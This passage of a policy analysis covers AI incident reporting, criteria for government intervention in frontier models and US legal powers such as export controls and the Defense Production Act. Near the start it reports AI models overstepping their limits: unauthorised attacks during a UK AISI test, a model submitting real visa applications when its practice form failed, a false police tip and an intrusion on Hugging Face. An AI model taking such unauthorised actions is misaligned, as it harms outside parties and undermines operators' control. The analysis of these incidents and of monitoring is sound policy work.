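People also disagree about what the incident meant. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames this and similar failures on badly built test environments, and argues that companies could have avoided them by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. On this view, the models did not outsmart anyone, and the remedy is better engineering. But that will not be enough if models increasingly look for ways around their limits. UK AISI's own incident gives some support to both views, because faulty instructions explained only some of the unauthorised attacks.

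The second case did less damage but took longer to come to light. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic informed the department on October 8. The department had processed none of the applications and found no damage to its systems.

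The first application was by then about five months old. Part of such a delay can occur because the company doesn't notice the incident. In another case from the same disclosure, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring immediate reporting would have removed only the last few days or weeks of that delay, so companies also need to monitor their models closely enough to find incidents quickly.

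### Getting companies to report

The White House task force on AI responded to the visa case by telling companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement, Aydogan reports. At its first formal meeting on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design the reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, and it has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

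A reporting system needs an agreed definition of an incident. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions nobody told it to take, and so compromising the limits its operator has set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In an ordinary cyber incident, the target is a computer system or its data. The Hugging Face intrusion appears to have been a control incident at OpenAI and a cyber incident at Hugging Face.

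The guidance also covers near-misses, in which an incident did not occur but was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. One near-miss proves little, but many could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm. The agencies ask companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did and find the underlying cause before restarting the system. Reports based on this work would help an analyst decide whether the model or the test environment was at fault.

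A company has reasons to withhold an incident report. Hoefer observes that an honest account of what failed and when engineers knew would also be useful to a regulator or a plaintiff. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a company that sells AI software. Such limits may encourage reporting, but they do not by themselves protect a company from private lawsuits. Thallam suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime.

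Developers' reports also leave out most of what criminals and foreign states do with AI, and the victims of attacks are a better source for this. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats was then close to expiring.

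Someone in government must also be able to act on the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that reporting laws in Europe, California and New York all assume that whoever receives a report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage.

### What national security practitioners believe

When there are few records of past events, governments rely on the judgement of experienced people. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The 111 respondents were current and former officials, military officers and outside experts, who answered more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15. Of the respondents, 87% had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years.

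| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Which AI threats to US national security are in your top three? | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding decisions to AI 39% |
| Where are the largest gaps in defence? | Speed of response 59%; laws and regulation 48%; coordination between government and companies 38% |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
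| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more |
| Is your estimate of that catastrophe at or above the most society should accept? | Yes for 61% of the 56 people who gave both figures |

The survey is better evidence of what worries this group than of how large the risks are. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, so people who already cared about AI risk were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, supported the work. The 61% figure represents only about 34 people.

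Answers on loss of control clustered towards both extremes, so an official who used the median of 33% as a probability would hide the disagreement among respondents. They also split 39% to 39% on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI reached human-level ability in all fields. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the answers do not reflect it.

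The survey's rankings are more useful. Respondents put disinformation second among AI threats, although the intelligence agencies had left it out of their public assessment four months before the survey closed. They most often named gaps in how government works, and fewer cited a lack of technology.

### The proposal for a fusion centre

Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre to deal with the lack of coordination. In a fusion centre, people from different organisations pool information that each holds separately. An analyst there could combine what companies know about their models and customers with what intelligence agencies know about groups seeking weapons, and judge whether a model would remove an obstacle that a real attacker faces.

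Her argument draws on the US restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026. She calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went, without agreed facts. She expects the next dispute to be about biology. Companies and government already share some information about cyberattacks, but she finds no established way for them to share information about biological threats, where the intelligence is much more secret.

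Rosen and Covino similarly want the government to designate a single point for collecting information about AI risk, and Egan and colleagues recommend sharing more information with the industry. Incident reports mostly go from companies to the government, whereas a fusion centre would also send intelligence to companies.

That would require the government to trust companies with secrets, and Hersman admits that trust between them was low after June. Telling more people what a hostile group is looking for also makes a leak more likely.

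Closer cooperation could also make officials too dependent on the companies they are assessing. Several respondents to the practitioner survey warned that a government without its own technical experts cannot separate industry hype from fact. A fusion centre would need staff who can check a company's claims about its own model. CAISI is the most obvious place to find them, but it has a small budget.

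## What should count as a reason to intervene?

Even a well-staffed fusion centre could only tell officials how large a danger is. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently. A government that wants to be consistent therefore needs to decide which kinds of evidence it will accept as grounds for a restriction. The main candidates are training compute, capability thresholds, marginal risk, failed safeguards, an actual incident, and the prospect that restraint will soon become impossible.

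### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). Companies above it had to tell the government about current and planned training, explain how they were protecting the model weights from theft, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, presumably because specialised biology models can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

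Crossing the compute threshold only created a duty to report. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* that the order did not encourage developers to share the models themselves before selling them. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The European Union still has a compute threshold in its AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has extra duties.

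A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training a model, so officials can use that estimate to decide whether to ask for a risk assessment before there is any model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using compute this way. Compute is also a number, so it leaves less room for dispute than the question of whether a model is dangerous, which experts can argue about for months.

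But the danger a given amount of compute can produce keeps changing. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a developer could reach it with 10²⁵ in about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. A threshold set at 10²⁶ would then miss it.

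Developers also have ways to stay below a training-compute threshold. They can reuse parts of existing models or fine-tune a smaller one, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses compute that the threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but needs only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length and make repeated attempts.

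Even people who want strict limits on AI training disagree about how much compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The strictest proposal would have made that illegal, while Biden's reporting threshold would not have required the developer to report it. Compute is a reasonable basis for choosing which developers to question, but it is a poor reason on its own to stop one.

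### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

A capability threshold is closer to the danger because it depends on what a model can do. The current American example is the classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409. Some experts want broader thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research. The participants preferred thresholds based on real effects, such as whether a model can automate research, work alone for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions.

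Thresholds for intervention tend to be either precise but narrow or meaningful but vague. A tester can check whether a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack, but it is much harder to tell when a model has begun to "contribute meaningfully" to a military decision. Barnett wants governments to track capabilities closely but accepts that benchmark results are hard to convert into a level of risk. Thresholds can also come to seem less important once AI systems reach them. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but that no single one changed policy much.

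Officials judge a model's marginal risk by comparing it with what people can already get. The US Commerce Department did this in the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule issued in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would normally refuse one. But it exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Blocking a sale achieves little if the buyer can download something better for free. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its licensing requirements.

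Marginal risk can hide accumulated danger because the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new open-weight model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the attacker's chance of success is about 2.6 times what it was. Officials could see this increase by comparing every model with the tools available in some fixed year. To see whether restricting one more model would help, they would still need to compare it with current tools.

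### Failed safeguards and actual incidents

A government may also act because a model's safeguards have failed, for instance when someone finds a jailbreak that gets the model to help with attacks it should refuse. The nearest American example is the restriction of two Claude models in June 2026. This criterion suits hosted models, because the developer can fix the fault and officials can then lift the restriction. It also allows a very capable model to stay on sale as long as its safeguards work.

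Treating any successful jailbreak as a reason to intervene would justify restricting almost every AI system, since UK AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. Officials therefore have to ask what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, how much skill it takes to use, and whether the attacker could get the same help from a model with no safeguards. The criterion is close to useless for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals.

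An actual incident is the hardest evidence to dismiss. After the mistaken visa applications, the White House task force could demand incident reports without anyone having to predict a danger.

This certainty comes only after the harm has happened. That may be acceptable for a few stray visa forms, but not for an engineered pathogen. For this reason, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal for federal hazard levels, rejects waiting for harm. It compares AI with weapons, which Pentagon staff inspect in the factory as well as after a misfire. Minor incidents and near-misses are more useful, because they can justify a modest restriction before anything serious occurs.

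### A point of no return

The last criterion is whether the government will still be able to intervene later. Officials would act now, without proof that a model is dangerous, because they might soon be unable to act at all. American controls on chip exports are the closest real example. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule built on chip controls from 2022 and 2023 and was meant to stop "countries of concern" from training advanced AI on American chips. A government can stop a company from exporting a chip, but it may never find one that smugglers have already moved.

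Nobody can predict when that point will come. Barnett admits that no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a developer trains a model what it will be able to do. The criterion gives officials a reason to act early but doesn't specify how early, so a determined advocate could use it to justify a restriction at almost any time.

### A worked decision

Whichever criterion they use, officials still have to compare the benefit of a restriction with its cost. One simple rule is to restrict a model for a period if

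p × r × L > C

Here *p* is the chance that the unrestricted model leads to a particular harm, and *r* is the share of that harm that the restriction would prevent. *L* is the loss if the harm occurs. *C* is the loss that the restriction itself causes, including the work that ordinary users can no longer do.

In a hypothetical case, a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack that would cost $1 trillion. Officials put the chance at 0.1% and expect a restriction to only halve it, because some attackers would find another model. The restriction's expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $500 million, so it is not worth imposing if it costs $1 billion. It would break even at *p* = C/(r × L), where *p* is the chance of the attack without the restriction, C is the restriction's cost, r is the share of the risk it averts, and L is the loss from the attack. Here that chance is 0.2%,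 twice the officials' estimate.

| Chance of the harm (p) | Expected gain from restricting | Worth a cost of $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $50 million | No |
| 0.1% | $500 million | No |
| 0.2% | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 1% | $5 billion | Yes |

The decision depends on *p*, which tests do not measure because it depends on attackers and defences as well as the model. Aviation regulators can estimate such probabilities from long records of past failures, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, but AI has no comparable record. In the invented case, doubling *p* is enough to reverse the decision. Expert estimates can differ by much more than that, as did the answers on loss of control in the practitioner survey.

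The share of the harm that a restriction would avert is also uncertain. Suppose the attack is equally likely at any time over three years, and open-weight models catch up after six months. Even a perfect restriction on this model would then avert a sixth of the harm. The break-even chance would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. It would fall again if defenders used the six months to repair their systems.

A very large loss can justify a restriction even when its probability is tiny. If *L* is $1,000 trillion, as it might be for a threat to civilisation, a chance of two in a million is enough to justify the same $1 billion restriction. Nobody can say whether the chance of such a catastrophe is two in a million or a tenth of that. The formula is therefore most useful for large but bounded harms, and people who disagree about extinction have to settle their differences in some other way.

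Whether a step is irreversible also affects the case for intervening now, because a government that can still act later has less need to act immediately. Suppose officials believe there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and a 90% chance that it is harmless. If it is dangerous, the chance of the $1 trillion attack over the coming year is 1%, so the overall chance is still 0.1%. Suppose also that three months of ordinary use will reveal whether the model is dangerous.

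If the model is hosted, officials can wait. If it then proves dangerous, nine months of risk remain, with a 0.75% chance of the attack. A restriction that averts half of this risk is worth $3.75 billion and costs $1 billion, for a net benefit of $2.75 billion. There is a 10% chance that officials will need to impose it, so the ability to wait and then act is worth 10% of the net benefit, or $275 million. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, officials lose that ability. They could therefore justify a three-month delay in publishing the weights if it cost less than $275 million, even though the same figures do not justify an immediate restriction on the hosted model.

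American policy has mostly done the opposite. The Diffusion Rule left developers free to publish weights, and the voluntary review scheme officials finished in August 2026 leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Open models have benefits, but officials who think a model is probably harmless have a better case for letting a company host it than for letting the company publish its weights.

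### Whether to wait for a demonstrated danger

Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond mainly to demonstrated capability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, so government testers need access before release. Officials then do not have to rely on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which have a poor record. In one analysis of 95 past predictions, those made by experts were indistinguishable from those made by non-experts.

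Waiting for a demonstration also limits the damage from acting too soon. Early rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers, and hold back the AI tools that defenders need. Officials can easily overlook these harms because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response, because the right response depends on circumstances that officials can't fully foresee.

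Barnett objects that for the most dangerous models, a demonstration comes too late. He means any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but the trained model can run on a few. Inspectors can find a huge data centre much more easily than watch every small cluster of chips in the world.

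Ordering the developer to delete the model would not guarantee that every copy was gone. Training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a country did delete every copy, it would have no reliable way to prove this to a rival.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse:

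- continued progress in algorithms;
- new methods that achieve more with less training;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of models that can operate and copy themselves without human help.

He considers six others difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining four, such as the political influence of AI companies, are reversible. Some of these developments also make others worse. For example, hidden chips matter more as algorithms improve, because a smaller cluster can then train a dangerous model.

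These classifications are one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning about copies and chips is sound. It supports a narrower conclusion than an immediate halt. Barnett recommends that governments prepare by locating existing chips, requiring location trackers on new ones, and keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories. He also wants them to start exchanging information about AI with China and to make companies report capabilities and incidents.

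He describes the costs as relatively small. That is plausible for reporting and diplomacy, but less so for chips that work only while a tracker is on, or for his suggestion that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers. Both would burden many firms that pose no danger. Still, a government can abandon a chip register if the danger fades, but it cannot later register chips that have already disappeared.

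Another group at RAND wants officials to plan for the worst case. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But they mostly had not planned for the hardest forms those trends could take, and had to improvise. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and officials could treat AI the same way.

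A sufficiently frightening scenario can be used to justify any precaution, which is a strong objection to restricting a model because of an imagined catastrophe. The objection is much weaker when officials only rehearse for the catastrophe, because a rehearsal costs little and often helps with milder emergencies too. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting made a similar distinction when they called for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking however AI develops.

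Scott Kupor, co-chair of the White House task force on AI, worries that rules will go out of date. In an interview with Curi (2026) for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, he warned against regulating on the basis of "a static set of knowledge". The Biden administration's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations supports his concern. It was little more than a year old when DeepSeek released R1, a widely used model trained with far less compute than that.

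But governments can write rules that are easy to change. Executive Order 14110 had the Commerce Department define and update the reporting conditions, and the European Commission can revise its compute threshold without going back to the full Parliament. Relying on officials' discretion also has drawbacks. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders do not know which models the unpublished American review framework covers. If a criterion is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company.

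Kupor and other officials put more faith in outside audits and direct reports to company boards, which they believe carry serious consequences under securities law. These consequences may make directors more careful, but securities law mainly protects investors, who can profit from a product that endangers other people.

A last group would rely less on restricting models and more on making society resilient to harm. In the best-known essay making this case, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that real-world barriers slow the effects of new AI abilities. They think governments should strengthen defences against misuse because they will struggle to stop the technology from spreading. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply a related idea to rivalry between states in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting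 Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, without trying to slow AI down.

In the formula, resilience lowers both *p* and *L*. Unlike a restriction on one company, it also helps against stolen, foreign and open-weight models. The case for resilience is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers, but weaker in biology, because vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare than a software patch. Both kinds of defence take time to prepare, and a temporary restriction can provide that time, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview did.

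### Matching the criterion to the target

People who disagree about intervention often have different restrictions in mind. A government can restrict a model's release, foreigners' access to it, its use inside the company that developed it, the training of a new model, or the overall pace of AI progress. Evidence that justifies one of these restrictions may be irrelevant to another.

| Target | Criteria that fit best | Main difficulty |
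|---|---|---|
| Release | Capability thresholds and marginal risk; failed safeguards if the model is hosted | Officials must decide about open weights before publication |
| Foreign access | Marginal risk and capability, together with who the users are | Foreign users may have good alternatives |
| Internal use | Incidents; capability in hacking, autonomous action and AI research | Officials may not know that the model exists |
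| Training | Compute; the capabilities of the developer's previous model; a point of no return | There is no finished model to test |
| Pace of progress | A point of no return; capability trends across the industry | One country acting alone gains little time |

Foreign access can mean either holding a model's weights or sending requests to a server that runs it, known as hosted access. The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as archived by AGORA, allowed approved data-centre operators to store controlled weights only in certain places and under strict security, but did not prohibit them from offering hosted access to models. This distinction makes sense if the main fear is that a rival state will copy the technology. If officials fear that foreign hackers will use the model, they have to control hosted access as well, which affects far more innocent customers.

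When a company uses a model internally, the public safeguards matter much less because its own engineers may work without them. Marginal risk is also a poor guide, since the company's newest model may have no equivalent elsewhere. It is more relevant whether the model has already acted outside its instructions and how much of the company's AI research it can do. Barnett considers the automation of research especially important because running a model that can do it could speed up the development of dangerous successors without any new large training run. He also thinks companies may be tempted to build such a model because its danger is less obvious than that of a model that can design a weapon.

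Before a training run there is no model to test or jailbreak, so officials have to rely on the planned compute and on what the developer's last model could do. If that model came close to a serious capability threshold, that is a better reason to intervene than any amount of planned compute.

Slowing AI progress as a whole needs the most evidence because it requires the greatest sacrifices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full plan for doing this. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it from 10²² upwards. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition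 would also restrict some research into algorithms, because better algorithms would gradually make the compute limits ineffective.

Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think advanced AI could cause human extinction. But they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A unilateral pause would therefore combine a very high *C* with a low *r*. A pause agreed with China but not enforced more widely might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Even an official who shares their estimate of the danger has little reason to slow American developers alone, unless the United States has a plan for using the six months or a realistic chance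 of persuading China to join.

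## What legal powers can a government use against a model?

An official who decides that a restriction would do more good than harm still needs a law that permits it. Congress has not passed such a law for frontier models, so American officials use powers it created for other purposes, such as controlling exports, imposing sanctions, and buying secure equipment for the armed forces. These powers mostly concern foreigners or the government's own purchases. None gives an agency clear authority to stop an American company from selling a model to American customers.

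### Export controls and is-informed letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by putting an item on a public list, so that every exporter faces the same conditions. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have added the weights of the most powerful closed models to that list.

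BIS can act faster by sending one company an "is-informed" letter to notify it that it now needs a licence for a given export. Just Security explains that the government keeps these letters secret and normally uses them for exports to particular customers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. They often come before wider, public restrictions.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

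The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

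Both grounds have limits. The regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for a licence requirement that broad.

The power to impose interim controls comes with procedural duties. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also raised the question of marginal risk by asking whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

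Export rules also exempt software that its owner has made widely available to the public. This exemption fits an open-weight model much better than Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic keeps secret. Export law may therefore be weakest against open-weight releases, which officials can't reverse.

### Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export?

If a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and a server in the United States answers it, the model's weights never leave the country. The June order still required a licence for this exchange. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model.

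If the programmer moves to Boston, the government has to rely on the deemed export rule. This rule treats anyone in the United States who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as having exported it to that person's country. For example, an engineer might need a licence to show a foreign colleague the design of a controlled machine. The case against the June order depends mainly on what "release" means.

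Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology behind it, and that potential access is not enough either. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. Giving an Anthropic employee direct access to the weights, however, probably does count as a release. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's staff than for its customers.

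Cloud computing is the closest comparison. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that the opinions were still on the BIS website in late June 2026. The firm takes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, though legislators also propose bills only to remove doubt.

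The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with enough effort, work back from object code to source code. Someone who receives object code has a copy of the program, while a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, so it is hard to see why using Fable 5 should count as a deemed export when receiving object code does not.

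The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce much of a model this way, access to the model gives it some of what it would gain from having the weights.

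Distillation is a good reason to worry about access, but a weaker reason to call every use an export. One programmer's questions transfer very little, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access is not a release. Distillation requires many queries, so it would better justify limits on bulk use, or on customers linked to foreign laboratories, than a licence requirement for every foreign user.

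Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the regulations might instead apply to a model's individual answers. They define technology partly as information required to develop, produce or use an item. An answer containing such information about a controlled item might therefore be technology, and the company would plainly have released it to the user. But the June letter restricted whole models, did not mention individual answers, and named no controlled item that the models would help anyone make.

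Existing rules therefore suggest that ordinary hosted use of a model is not an export. The government might still win in court, because Congress appears to have accepted that the Bureau of Industry and Security can define exports to include some releases inside the country, and judges are often reluctant to overrule officials on national security.

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, could have settled the question. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had developers in Canada who lost access, according to The Next Web (2026). On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under both export law and emergency economic law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

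The court never ruled on the export question. Legion dropped the suit after the government allowed foreign access again, and the case was dismissed, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again. The next challenge may also end without a ruling, because a restriction can do serious commercial damage in a few weeks and still end before a judge decides the case.

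### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can then block dealings with particular countries, companies or people.

Sanctions under IEEPA can cover some services that export law may not. For instance, American sanctions on Russia already prohibit certain cloud-based services, so officials using sanctions would not have to describe access to a hosted model as an export. If they wanted to cut off a named foreign laboratory, sanctions would probably be a firmer legal basis than the theory behind the June letter.

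But IEEPA does not let the president restrict "informational materials", an exemption that protects the exchange of ideas across borders. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers fall under this exemption. A model closely resembles a publication when it explains history, but less so when it breaks into a computer network for a user. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, and because IEEPA requires a foreign threat, it is a poor tool for restricting American users.

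### Rules on foreign technology in American networks

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019, applies IEEPA to technology entering the country. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in communications and computing products linked to foreign adversaries when they pose an undue security risk. In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

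Officials could try to use the same power to stop American businesses from buying access to a Chinese model from its developer, or perhaps from building the model into products. They would need to show both a link to a foreign adversary and a risk to American users.

A ban would be difficult to enforce against an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, though Commerce could threaten companies that use the model commercially. The power also can't be used against an American model. The Harvard Law Review essay considers whether officials could have used the power to justify the June order, and concludes that a rule aimed at imports is a poor fit for a ban on exports.

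### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Under it, the president can require companies to put orders needed for national defence ahead of other work, and can direct how they allocate materials, services and facilities. The government can also use the Act to gather information from industry. President Biden relied on it for the reporting duties in his 2023 order.

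The Defense Production Act is the main American precedent for making AI companies disclose what they are building. Biden's order requiring those reports is no longer in force, so the government would need a new one to revive them. The Act is an awkward tool for restraining a model because Congress designed it to get goods produced. An official might argue that it allows the government to take over a data centre for defence work, which would delay a commercial training run as a side effect, but that would be a large and untested extension of the law.

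In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits in its contract. He chose another power instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed this.

### When Anthropic limited military use

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June because of what foreigners might do with them. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic because the company would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose.

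The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

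In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of the resulting cases, noted that the two measures were contradictory, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the label treated it as a threat.

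Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Agencies began to comply the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing Anthropic's models, sent the company stop-work orders. The dispute over contract terms may therefore have disrupted one of the government's few classified ways to learn what a frontier model can do.

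On March 3 Defence Secretary Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. One, which grew out of a 2010 effort to protect military systems from sabotage, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. He must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws cover what the government and its contractors buy, so neither can keep a model off the public market.

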